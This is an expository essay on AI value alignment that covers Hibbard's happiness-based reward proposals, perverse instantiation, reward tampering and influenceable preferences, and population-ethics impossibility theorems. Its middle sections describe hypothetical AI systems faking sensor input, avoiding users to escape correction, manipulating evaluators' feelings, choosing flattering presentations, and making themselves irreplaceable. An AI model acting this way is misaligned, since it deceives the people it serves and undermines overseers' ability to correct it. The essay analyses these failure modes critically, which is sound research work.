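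### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed giving intelligent machines an unconditional love of all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their source of reward. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and to value it. Hibbard saw a danger that a machine maximising average happiness would count the deaths of unhappy people as an improvement. He wanted machines to value each person, more like a mother who values each of her children.

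In a 2003 mailing-list exchange, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine could also satisfy Hibbard's rule with a euphoria drug, or with vast numbers of tiny mannequins that looked and sounded happy. He said the machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people.

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that any intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. A baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk, and later values much more about her. Hibbard loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

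This reply is weak because Hibbard presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. A machine that valued only the sound could have an excellent model of family life and still choose the tape recording, because it would require fewer resources and be more reliable.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about this again in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy would surely be able to tell a smiley face from a human face.

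Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answers that a machine can tell two things apart and still put them in the same category. Suppose its trainers label three human smiles "yes" and some frowns, cats and boats "no". The rules "count human smiles" and "count anything shaped like a smile" both fit every label. The labels don't determine which rule the machine learns, because the examples included no smiley faces. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, adds that nobody would correct the mistake in time. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers have no chance to show disapproval of them.

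More varied training examples would help with this, and AI systems today easily distinguish cartoons from faces. But Yudkowsky also has an objection that doesn't depend on classification errors. Even if the machine counts exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, once it is powerful enough it can get the most smiles by fixing people's faces into permanent ones.

In 2004, Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's agreement would keep updating the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the machine would then manufacture that agreement.

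Another member of the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, objected that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that the machine should look for signs of long-term life satisfaction, which people in that condition don't show. He also asked why a machine that understood people would do something to them that they clearly wouldn't want. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would act only on what makes them happy. The difference matters because people would object before the change, while the machine is rewarded for how happy they are after it.

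Hibbard conceded the main point six years later in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), which says that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He calls the argument about smiley faces moot because his proposal fails whether or not that argument is right.

### Asking people as they are now

Hibbard's fix changes who gives the rating. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) describes two AI systems. The first only learns, by observing people as they talk with AI assistants of roughly human ability and building a model of the world that includes a model of each person. The second uses this model to choose actions.

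Let z′ be a possible future and h_d(z′) be what happens to a person d in it. An obvious way to score that future is

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′))

The first bracket shows which version of d gives the rating, and the second shows what she is rating. Here the rating comes from the person d would have become in that future, whom the system may have altered. Hibbard replaces it with

u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′))

where z_m is the state of the world when the acting system starts. The system takes its model of d as she is now, lets the model explore an interactive simulation of the future, and asks for a rating between 0 and 1.

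Suppose the system could perform brain surgery that leaves d permanently pleased with everything. The altered d would rate her life at 1.0, but the present d, on seeing that future, rates it at 0.1. Both would rate a life with ordinary help at 0.7. The original formula therefore scores surgery above help, 1.0 to 0.7, while the repaired formula scores help above surgery, 0.7 to 0.1. The system no longer gains anything by performing the surgery, though it may be just as capable of doing so.

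Hibbard applies the same reasoning to the list of people whose ratings count. The system counts the ratings of those alive at the start, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives people who have died a score of zero and keeps them in the average. If they were left out, the system could raise the average by letting dissatisfied people die.

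Hibbard also changes how the ratings are combined. Suppose nine people rate a plan 0.9 and the tenth rates it 0, while all ten rate another plan 0.8. The plain averages are 0.81 and 0.80, so the system would choose the plan that one person finds worthless. Hibbard therefore passes each rating through a function that rises more slowly as ratings get higher before averaging them. With the square root, for example, the averages are about 0.85 and 0.89, so the system would choose the second plan.

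These ratings are stated judgements and need not be feelings. The present d might give the surgery 0.1 because it horrifies her, or because she has calmly concluded that a life without real choices is a poor one. The low rating protects her equally well in either case. Measuring her feelings wouldn't protect her if the system did it after the operation. So Hibbard's repair supports using people's present evaluations, but gives no special reason to use feelings rather than stated judgements.

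Hibbard claims that his system would take no unintended action that a large majority of people abhor, though he admits he can't prove that it avoids all unintended behaviour. The claim is plausible for outcomes that people see clearly. If 80 percent of people rate an outcome 0.05 and the rest rate it 1.0, the average rating is 0.24, and leaving things alone would usually score higher.

But the present d explores only a short stretch at the end of each predicted history. If the system has killed people and hidden the evidence by then, she may see a pleasant town and find nothing to object to. The system also scores earlier moments, so she might come across the killings in one of those. Even then, centuries of pleasant years could outweigh a few terrible ones.

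### Six perverse cases

Aliman and Kester test their proposal on six examples of perverse instantiation. They take two from Nick Bostrom and two from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and add two of their own.

| Goal | What the AI does | A remedy without present feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyses our faces into beaming smiles | Measure wellbeing instead of smiles |
| Make us happy | Puts electrodes in our pleasure centres | Use a fuller measure of wellbeing |
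| Make all people happy | Kills everyone, since nobody is then unhappy | Give no credit for an empty world |
| Make all people happy | Lobotomises everyone | Use a fuller measure of wellbeing |
| Make all people flourish | Kills everyone | Give no credit for an empty world |
| Make all people flourish | Secretly kills people until the few left all flourish | Count what the dead have lost |

Aliman and Kester agree that a better measure of wellbeing deals with the smile, electrode and lobotomy cases. They don't propose the remedies for the other three, but those remedies are also ordinary. Each of the six cases therefore has a solution that doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the plan.

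Still, a designer has to think of these solutions one at a time, and the next perverse plan may need one that nobody has thought of. Present revulsion would count against all six plans without anyone having to foresee them. This is the best argument for including present feelings, and it requires only that revulsion be a reliable sign that a plan is bad, even if it isn't what makes the plan bad.

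A numerical example shows how much the warning matters in the secret killings. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 7. The system can leave them alone, or secretly kill eight of them and raise the two survivors to 9. If the objective is average welfare, the killings score 9 and leaving everyone alone scores 7.

Now suppose that evaluators learn of both options. Their mean reaction is −10 to the killing and +3 to leaving everyone alone. Add these reactions to average welfare with a weight of k:

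Killing: 9 − 10k

Leaving everyone alone: 7 + 3k

Leaving everyone alone scores higher than the killing when 7 + 3k > 9 − 10k, or k > 2/13 (about 0.15). At k = 0.1, the killing scores 8.0 and leaving everyone alone scores 7.3, while at k = 0.2 the scores are 7.0 and 7.6. This sum is only an illustration, since Aliman and Kester don't propose adding a reaction to a separate welfare score.

Because the killings are secret, the reactions counted must be those evaluators would have if they knew. If only actual feelings counted, the killing would score 9 at any weight, and leaving everyone alone would score higher only if k were above 2/3.

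Even with informed evaluators, a weighted reaction penalizes killing but doesn't forbid it. At k = 0.2, the system would again choose the killing if it could raise the survivors' welfare to 9.7, because 9.7 − 2 = 7.7 and leaving everyone alone scores 7.6. A system that can keep raising welfare will eventually be able to outweigh any fixed penalty. To prevent this, designers could limit how much welfare can add to the score or forbid the killing outright.

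A utilitarian would instead blame the averaging, which treats people who have died as if they had never counted. Total welfare is 2 × 9 = 18 after the killing and 10 × 7 = 70 without it, so an objective that used the total would not have chosen the killing. Hibbard warned of this problem with averaging in 2001, before anyone had proposed augmented utilitarianism.

This diagnosis is right for the numbers in the example, but using the total doesn't remove the problem in general. Suppose the system can kill all ten people and replace them with twelve new people who each score 7. The total would rise from 70 to 84, so a system maximising it would choose the killing, and most people would be as horrified as before. Hibbard's fixed list would rule out this plan, since the dead would score zero and the replacements wouldn't be on the list. A rule against killing would also rule it out. Both safeguards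 work without counting present feelings, but they require a designer who has thought about replacement.

### Plans that nobody understands

A warning works only if evaluators notice what is wrong. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* expects advanced systems to use models of the world that no human could follow. Hibbard's design therefore has the AI system predict the results and people only judge them, whereas voters in an election have to predict what each policy would do.

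This helps, but people can also overlook things in a result. Suppose a system designs a new electricity grid. Evaluators explore a future with cheap power and clean air, and they like it. The design also makes the system impossible to replace, because no human engineer could run the grid without it. This is visible only in the control software, where few evaluators would look. Those who miss it feel no alarm, and the objective counts their calm as approval.

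Someone could tell them about the software, and their feelings might change at once. But a large plan has thousands of consequences, and nobody can react to them all, so whoever decides which ones to mention has a lot of influence over the score.

### Presentations chosen to please

If the AI system decides how to present a plan, it can raise the plan's score without improving the plan. Suppose there are three accurate ways to present the grid plan, and evaluators' reactions to them average +2, +4 and +7. A rival plan gets +6 however it is presented. A system that maximizes the score will choose the grid plan and show people the +7 version, without telling them anything false.

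*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simple version of this problem. A simulated robot gets rewards for pushing diamonds into a goal area, and its reward function measures success from what the robot's camera shows. The robot can in effect stick pictures of diamonds onto the lens, so it gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and looking at the goal area.

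Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's remedy, which is to base the reward on what the system believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. A robot that put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera can work out that they aren't diamonds. The remedy works only if the reward function can read the system's beliefs correctly. If the reward function is a person's reaction, the original difficulty returns. The person can't feel anything about a list of numbers inside a computer, so something has to turn the numbers into words or images, and the person then reacts to those.

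In Hibbard's design, the acting system supplies the visualisation software, but the evaluator can steer it, so she can see parts that a film-maker might have left out. Designers could also fix in advance how plans are presented. That would stop the system from picking the most flattering presentation of the grid, but it could still pick plans whose worst features are hard to see in the standard one.

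Aliman and Kester list related dangers for future work, including hostile people changing the utility function or attacking an AI system's sensors. In this section's examples, the danger comes from the system's own search for a high score, so keeping intruders out wouldn't remove it.

### Changing feelings before anyone measures them

A system could also change the values of the people who judge outcomes. In Hibbard's design, human-level AI assistants talk with people while the learning system builds its model of their values. He argues that the learning system has no reason to distort anything, since it takes no actions and the conversations are over before it computes its answer. He also keeps the assistants separate so that none can build a model of society. But months of conversation could change what people value, and the model would then contain the changed values.

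The problem gets worse once a powerful system starts acting and consults people repeatedly. Everitt and colleagues consider a rule under which a system always judges its plans by its current reward function, even if it expects the function to change. This seems to remove any reason to tamper with the function, because changing it wouldn't make the system's current plans score higher.

That depends on whether the system plans for the change. In another version of the diamond game, the robot starts with a faulty function that rewards rocks, and its user would correct the function if the robot visited. An ordinary reward-maximising robot changes its function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A robot that uses its current function and anticipates corrections stays away from the user and collects rocks, because it would stop collecting them after a correction. A robot that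 uses its current function but ignores the possibility of being corrected doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

If people's feelings replace the reward function, the counterpart of the robot that avoids its user is a system with an incentive to keep the public feeling as it does today. For example, if people currently love private cars, the system has a reason to keep them away from anything that might change their minds. A system that ignores future changes in people's feelings seems much safer.

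However, Everitt and colleagues' result for that safer system assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the system's own actions. This may be roughly true of some computer code, but people act on their feelings. Suppose the reactions collected so far favour the dam, but angry residents are blocking it in court. Calming them would get the dam built sooner, so the system has a reason to change their feelings even though the change won't affect how it scores the dam.

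Another option is to use the reactions people would have had if the system had followed some harmless fixed policy. This removes the reward for manipulation, but it can also make the system ignore people who changed their minds for good reasons. If residents turn against the dam after the system's survey finds a crack in the rock, their new fear might not count, because nobody would have done the survey under the harmless policy.

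Everitt and colleagues also describe systems that treat what people express as evidence about a fixed objective that the system can't alter. A feeling the system had produced itself would be poor evidence, much as a doctor learns little about a patient's pain after giving her morphine. This fits the view that feelings are evidence of what is good but don't make it good. But the designer must specify in advance how feelings relate to the true objective, including how manipulation distorts them. If the designer gets this wrong, the system may dismiss sincere objections as noise.

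### Which version of a person should judge?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when an AI system can change the people it is trying to satisfy. They represent a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, by θ. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can score differently under different values of θ.

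In the main example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't currently want this, and scores the first exposure −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure +100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's feelings at that moment, the total for exposing him is positive by the third step. This is a form of the surgery problem, and it arises from the natural-sounding aim of making people as happy as possible at every moment.

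Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Whose judgement scores each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at that moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person as she is at the end | The system gains by winning her over by any means |
| The person as she was at the start | She may be locked into old views, or miserable later |
| The person as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her improve on that path, and may still push her off it |
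| The person at that moment, with any influence on her development forbidden | Often only inaction is allowed |
| The person now, with the system looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
| One privileged version, such as her unbiased self | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version she could become, each of whom must find the plan at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction is allowed |

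Hibbard's repair uses the person as she was at the start, as does any objective that consults people once and keeps their answers. Such an objective protects Bob if he starts out as he is now. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts running, it will keep him that way and draw him back if he begins to doubt.

A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial wishes may still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would come to hate it if he became one. A system that follows his initial wishes encourages him to write and keeps him at it, even though he later rejects the plan and scores every moment of his life at −10, because it doesn't count his later views.

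In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to run the world today. His design regularly relearns people's values so that it doesn't rely on old ones, and Aliman and Kester's feedback loop has the same purpose. But Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining may not help someone whose values are already locked in. If Bob is asked again after he has become a conspiracy theorist, he will say that he wants more conspiracy theories.

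They conclude that all eight objectives either permit harmful influence or are too cautious. The mathematics also doesn't determine which influences are harmful. Bob's numbers could equally describe a man who hates exercise until a fitness app gets him started, and then loves it. Many people would think the app had been good for him.

More recent work focuses on this distinction between good and bad influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of moral preference, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it perhaps should ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change, which a record of feelings doesn't show. If residents' average reaction to the dam goes from −7 in March to −2 in June, they may have learned that the town moved the graves long ago, or a relentless campaign may have worn them down.

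*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that an objective that only satisfies the preferences people express gives no way to distinguish respecting those preferences from shaping them. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that alignment should be about regulating how AI systems influence human preferences. Designers would then have to decide which kinds of influence to allow before asking whose reactions to maximise.

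Aliman and Kester's framework has one advantage here because it scores the whole change from one state to another. If the description of each state includes what people feel and value, evaluators can react to the prospect of being changed. Carroll and colleagues say their own model can't directly express attitudes toward being changed, and that adding them might help capture which influences are legitimate. Present people would probably recoil from the surgery and welcome the fitness app.

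People's reactions to other changes are harder to guess. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, leaves open how people today would value futures in which they have different values. Derek would gladly agree to become a poet, so asking him first wouldn't protect him from the change.

Small changes are a problem too. A woman who rates the surgery at 0.1 today might rate a mild mood-lifting implant at 0.75, just above the 0.7 she gives ordinary help. After a year with the implant, she might prefer a stronger one. Ten years later she might rate the surgery at 0.9, having approved every step. A system that regularly updated its record of her ratings would then perform the surgery, while one that still relied on her original ratings would refuse. But the second system would also refuse if she had spent those ten years thinking carefully about the surgery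 and had changed her mind for good reasons.

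## Does it escape the impossibility theorems of population ethics?

Aliman and Kester also think that counting present feelings would avoid a problem in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can meet all the conditions on certain short lists, though each condition is plausible. This matters for an AI system with long-term plans, because its choices may affect how many people ever live. Aliman and Kester accept that the proofs are sound, but deny that they count against a function that depends on the evaluator's mental state.

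### The Repugnant Conclusion

Aliman and Kester compare two policies. One leads to population A, about 10 billion people with very high welfare. The other leads to population Z, about 10,000 billion people whose lives are only just worth living. Suppose each person in A has a welfare of 100 and each person in Z has 0.2, where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. Total welfare is then 1,000 billion in A and 2,000 billion in Z, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare prefers Z.

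Making the people in A happier doesn't help, because a large enough Z will always rank above A. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes his original wording, which applies to any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life.

An obvious repair is to use average welfare, which favours A by 100 to 0.2, but averaging can also favour creating someone whose life is worse than nothing over creating people whose lives are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). He starts with one person at 100 and compares adding two people at +1 with adding one person at −1. The average is 34 with the two people and 49.5 with the one. A compromise by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in which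 population size adds less value as it grows, still favours the bad life by about 94 to 92.

Another repair subtracts a fixed amount, say 10, from each person's welfare before adding up. Population Z then gets a negative score, as intended. But adding ten people with welfare 5 changes the total by −50, while adding one person with welfare −20 changes it by only −30, so the function again ranks adding the bad life higher. Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking that meets three modest conditions leads to the Repugnant Conclusion or the Sadistic Conclusion, or ranks an unequal population above an equal one of the same size that has higher average welfare.

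### Four conditions that can't all hold

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents a simpler theorem, also from Arrhenius. The proof uses four populations.

| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 |
| B | 10 billion at 101, and 990 billion at 1 |
| C | 1,000 billion at 2 |
| D | 1,000 billion at 3 |

The steps below follow the proof by Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, with numbers filled in.

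1. B is at least as good as A. Everyone in A gains, and the extra people have lives worth living. This is the Dominance Addition Condition.
2. C is at least as good as B. A minority gives up its advantage so that a far larger, worse-off group can gain. This is the Inequality Aversion Condition.
3. D is better than C, because it has the same number of people, all equal and all better off. This is the Egalitarian Dominance Condition.
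4. A is at least as good as D. The Quality Condition requires that some population of excellent lives be at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, and A is meant to be such a population.

Steps 1 to 3 imply that D is better than A, which contradicts step 4. The exact numbers don't matter, because Inequality Aversion requires only that some number of badly off people be large enough to justify levelling. At 990 billion, B and C have the same total welfare, but a larger number would lead to the same contradiction.

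The proof also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A.

Philosophers can reject any of the four conditions. Some accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject the Quality Condition. Others might reject Inequality Aversion because they think no number of small gains can make up for losing whatever makes a life excellent. Thomas notes that Inequality Aversion is less plausible if welfare has such sharp breaks in value.

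Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't avoid all the impossibility theorems. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves another one whose conditions allow the Repugnant Conclusion. They do rule out the worse conclusion that a population with any number of terrible lives is better than one of excellent lives, as long as it also has enough lives that are barely worth living.

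### Eckersley's case for uncertainty

Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the impossibility theorems are a practical problem for AI. An AI system that allocates doctors' time in a hospital affects how long people live, how well they live and whether they have children. Whoever writes its objective has to weigh these effects against each other.

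Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the theorem. If the learned function ranks every outcome, it still violates one of the theorem's conditions, and Eckersley expects the same conflicts to appear in human supervisors' answers when they compare options two at a time. Adding total and average welfare with fixed weights doesn't work well either, because the total outweighs the average once the population is large enough. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for a designer to simply give up one of the conditions while people disagree so much about which one.

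He proposes that high-stakes systems leave some comparisons open. To avoid the contradiction, they must leave open at least two of the four comparisons above. If a designer keeps steps 1 to 3 and leaves open only whether A is better than D, those steps still imply, by transitivity, that D is better than A. If the designer also leaves B and C uncompared, that no longer follows, and the contradiction disappears.

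The system could instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of being broken. With n conditions in the cycle, this minimum is 1/n.

Neither version satisfies all the conditions. A partial ranking fails less badly, because it leaves some outcomes unranked instead of ranking them wrongly. But the system still has to act, even when its options are unranked. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a plan that is clearly better, and he admits that none of these is ideal.

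Always choosing the option that is more likely to be better can send the system round in circles. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/4 to each of these rankings, from best to worst:

D, C, B, A

A, D, C, B

B, A, D, C

C, B, A, D

B beats A in three of the four rankings, C beats B in three, D beats C in three, and A beats D in three. A system that always switched to whichever population was more likely to be better would cycle through all four forever. Eckersley's more cautious rule avoids this by acting only when one option is clearly the most likely to be best. Here each population has a 1/4 chance of being best, so the system would ask for supervision, and the supervisor would have to resolve the conflict.

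### How feelings are supposed to help

In their 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester present Eckersley's use of uncertainty as one way around the theorems and their own framework as another. They attribute both the Repugnant Conclusion and the secret killings to a function that leaves out how people now feel about the outcome. They argue that the theorems no longer apply once the function includes those feelings.

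To support this, they imagine a population Z₀ that exists now and is about as large and poor as Z. Its members can choose a policy that leads to Z or one that leads to A. To them, the move to A might be the repugnant one, because shrinking from 10,000 billion people to 10 billion could involve dying out or even genocide. The ranking of A and Z therefore depends on who is judging and where they start.

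The example shows that people care how a population comes about. But it changes both the evaluators and the route to A at once, so it can't show whether feelings contribute to the result.

### One evaluator at one time

Suppose an AI system can settle an empty planet with population A, B, C or D. Nobody dies or loses anything under any plan. An evaluator named Ingrid considers all four in one afternoon and scores them by how she feels: +8 for A, +9 for B, −2 for C and −1 for D. Her scores satisfy three of the conditions but violate Inequality Aversion, because she scores B above C.

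Any four scores she could give would break at least one condition. Numbers always form a complete and transitive ranking, and the proof doesn't depend on where the ranking comes from. Aliman and Kester's function Uₓ(s, a, s′) gives every transition a number, so the theorem applies to it for any one evaluator at any one time. It also applies to a society's total, because the sum of people's numbers is also a number.

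Ingrid's feelings might not fit any set of numbers. When she compares the plans in pairs, she might prefer B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D, and Uₓ would then have to misrepresent at least one of her preferences. Many people presumably feel some pull in each of these directions, or the four conditions wouldn't seem plausible. If she feels torn and can't rank some of the plans, her feelings support a partial ranking. That is Eckersley's remedy, and it doesn't require a function based on feelings.

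This raises a problem for the security test in *Requisite Variety*, in which Aliman and Kester imagine an attacker looking for orderings that most people would consider unethical. If most people hold all four intuitions, the attacker can use these four populations against any function that assigns numbers to outcomes, however much affective information it includes.

Aliman and Kester could reply that the conditions compare populations only when other things are equal, and that Ingrid's feelings about the four plans differ. Arrhenius considers a similar objection about values such as liberty, and answers it by comparing only populations that are equally good in those other respects. This works for feelings too if they are just one part of the score, because the theorem then applies to the rest.

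If the score depends only on feelings, all four plans score the same when feelings are held equal. D then no longer ranks above C, although everyone in D is better off. Aliman and Kester could insist that the conditions never apply because feelings are never equal, but the function could then rank C above D whenever D made evaluators sadder. It would escape the theorem because it would no longer guarantee that making everyone better off is an improvement.

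The 2022 chapter also contrasts utilitarian functions, which score "time snapshots", with functions that cover a whole stretch of time. But the theorem already covers more than a snapshot, because Arrhenius defines a population as a set of lives and the welfare levels in Thomas's proof measure whole lifetimes.

This also weakens the Z₀ example. If moving to A kills almost everyone in Z₀, the outcome includes nearly 10,000 billion shortened lives as well as the happy lives in A. A utilitarian who counts whole lives would include those losses, so she wouldn't simply be comparing A with Z.

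### When the ranking depends on where people start

Aliman and Kester are right that the theorem doesn't apply if there is no single ranking of populations. Under Uₓ(s, a, s′), A can score above Z when people start from today's world and below Z when they start from Z₀. This isn't a contradiction, because Aliman and Kester have dropped the assumption that one population is better than another regardless of the starting point. But each starting point still has its own ranking, and the argument about Ingrid applies to each ranking.

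Other philosophers and economists have considered making goodness depend on who exists. The idea draws support from a common instinct that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (2005) illustrates this instinct with road safety. Many of the people saved from dying on the roads will go on to have children, but most of us don't count the children's good lives among the benefits of saving their parents.

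Taken literally, this instinct conflicts with transitivity. If adding a woman with a welfare of 1 leaves the world as good as before, and adding the same woman with a welfare of 5 does too, then, by transitivity, the two results are equally good. Yet the second is better for her and worse for nobody. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) argues that the instinct, correctly interpreted, can survive Broome's objections.

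The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed that goodness is relative to the people who exist. Broome objected that, on such a view, the ranking of outcomes reverses once new people exist. Suppose Mara is deciding whether to have a child.

| Mara's choice | Mara's welfare | Child's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 5 | None |
| Have a child and neglect it | 6 | 1 |
| Have a child and care for it | 4 | 4 |

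Before the birth, only Mara's welfare counts, so the best plan is to have a child and neglect it. After the birth, the child's welfare counts too. Caring for the child then scores 8 and neglecting it scores 7, so the best plan is now to care for it, although nobody has learned anything new. Mara ends up at 4, which is worse by her original standard than having no child.

Feelings can soften this problem, because most prospective parents would be horrified by a plan to neglect their child. They also help with a test in *Week 3*, an Oxford seminar handout. The test requires theories without a single measure of overall goodness to explain why we ought to create a blissful population and not a hellish one, even if entirely different people would live in each. A function that counts only the welfare of people alive today might rank the two equally, but those people would care which one was created.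 The protection of people in the hellish population would then depend on how strongly people alive today felt about them.

Reversals can still happen whenever new evaluators feel differently from earlier ones. Aliman and Kester want society to update the function regularly, so suppose it does so after every change and the majority's reaction decides. The people in A welcome a move to B, because all of them gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. In B, 990 billion of the 1,000 billion people would gain from a move to C, so the majority approves it. Everyone in C would gain from D. The updates would therefore lead society to D, and so to the Repugnant Conclusion, with majority approval at every step, although the people in A would have rejected D if asked about it directly. The people in D wouldn't vote to return, because that would mean losing 990 billion people.

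The people in A could prevent this by refusing the move to B, but to stop later people from voting, they would have to turn down an improvement for everyone alive. They could also forbid updates, but that would make their own feelings the permanent standard, which economists call a dictatorship of the present.

Giving up transitivity altogether doesn't help much either. Arrhenius reports that the theorems can be restated in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. They then lead to situations where every available action is forbidden, so a system choosing how to settle the empty planet would have no permissible plan.

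### Could a function over histories do the same?

Hibbard's utility functions over whole histories can penalise killing, as Uₓ(s, a, s′) can, but they don't need to count anyone's feelings. A history h contains the starting state, the action and everything that follows, and U(h) is its score.

For example, suppose U(h) is the average welfare at the end minus 150 times the share of the starting population that the plan kills. If people start from today's world and neither plan kills anyone, A scores 100 and Z scores 0.2. If they start from Z₀ and reach A through genocide, the plan kills 99.9 percent of them, so A scores 100 − 149.85 = −49.85 while Z still scores 0.2. This function includes no feelings, yet it reproduces both verdicts in Aliman and Kester's example. But it doesn't escape the theorem, because on the empty planet A scores 100 and B scores 2, which breaks Dominance Addition.

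Philosophers call this kind of move "consequentialising". They take something that matters in a moral theory, such as whether someone broke a promise, and treat it as part of the outcome. They can then restate the theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome.

Some rules are harder to restate. Suppose a rule forbids you to kill one person even to stop someone else from killing five. If every killing subtracts 10, killing the one scores −10 and refusing scores −50, so the killing ranks higher. To match the rule, your ranking could subtract 100 for a killing you commit and 10 for one that someone else commits. Other people would have different rankings, in which their own killings subtract 100, and this approach is called agent-relative consequentialism.

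Aliman and Kester say that their framework isn't an attempt to consequentialise ethical theories. They also distinguish it from agent-relative consequentialism, which they describe as a theory of what people ought to do that has no grounding in science and assumes we already understand what it means for something to be better relative to a person. Their x also refers to the person who judges, whereas the index in an agent-relative theory refers to the person who acts.

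These differences in purpose and in where the numbers come from don't change what the function can represent. For a fixed evaluator at a fixed time, Uₓ(s, a, s′) is already a function over short histories, because the same history always gets the same score. The function can also include her hypothetical reaction to a secret plan, because that reaction depends only on the plan and her state at that time.

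When two evaluators disagree about the same history, no single function represents both. But the AI system needs one score to act on, so it adds their scores, and the total is again a function over histories. When society updates the total, the system gets a different function and may reverse its earlier plans, as in Mara's case.

Feelings could still help designers decide what U(h) should be, including which of the four conditions to give up. Moberger argues in *Impossible Ethics* that the theorems don't show that moral intuitions are unreliable, so designers needn't ignore intuitions just because they conflict. If a survey found that most people would rather give up Inequality Aversion than accept D over A, that would be some reason to prefer Ingrid's ranking to a utilitarian's. A utilitarian could reply that nobody can picture 990 billion lives, so reactions to that number may have little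 to do with what those lives are worth.

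## Are feelings a good guide to what is valuable?

In the reply about the 990 billion lives, the utilitarian assumes that those lives have value whatever anyone feels about them, so people's feelings about that value can be mistaken. Many philosophers since the eighteenth century have thought instead that value depends on how people respond to things. If they are right, people's reactions to a plan might be the standard for judging it, not just evidence of its value.

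### Value that depends on responses

Sentimentalism is the view that feelings play the leading role in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces it with a story. A handyman spends a day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows and asks for no payment. The neighbour's wife cooks lunch for her husband and offers the handyman nothing. A few days later the neighbour suggests that they take a diving course together. The handyman says he can't afford it, and the neighbour goes alone. Most people who hear the story dislike the neighbour and also think he acted wrongly. Sentimentalists hold that the feeling drives the judgement.

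David Hume thought that to approve of someone's character is to feel a particular pleasure when considering it apart from our own interests. This pleasure comes through sympathy, by which we share other people's joys and pains. But Hume noticed that sympathy doesn't match our judgments of character. We feel more for friends than for strangers, yet we can think equally well of an honest stranger. We also think no worse of a generous man when prison keeps him from helping anyone. Hume concluded that people correct their first feelings by considering a character from a shared point of view, because they would constantly contradict one another if each judged from their own position.

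Hume's friend Adam Smith thought that we sympathize by imagining ourselves in another person's place, and that resentment is proper when every impartial bystander would go along with it. AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* (2020) interprets this "impartial spectator" as a modest ideal observer theory, which specifies when people's responses are reliable. Both Hume and Smith therefore treated first reactions as open to correction.

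The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives the general form of modern theories in this tradition:

x is M if and only if S would have response R to x in circumstances C

Here x might be an action and M might be wrongness. Because of the word "would", an undetected murder, or the secret killings, can count as wrong under the formula even though nobody actually disapproves of them. But the formula leaves S, R and C open, so it also fits an absurd theory given as an example in the encyclopedia, that an action is wrong if J. Edgar Hoover would snicker at it first thing in the morning.

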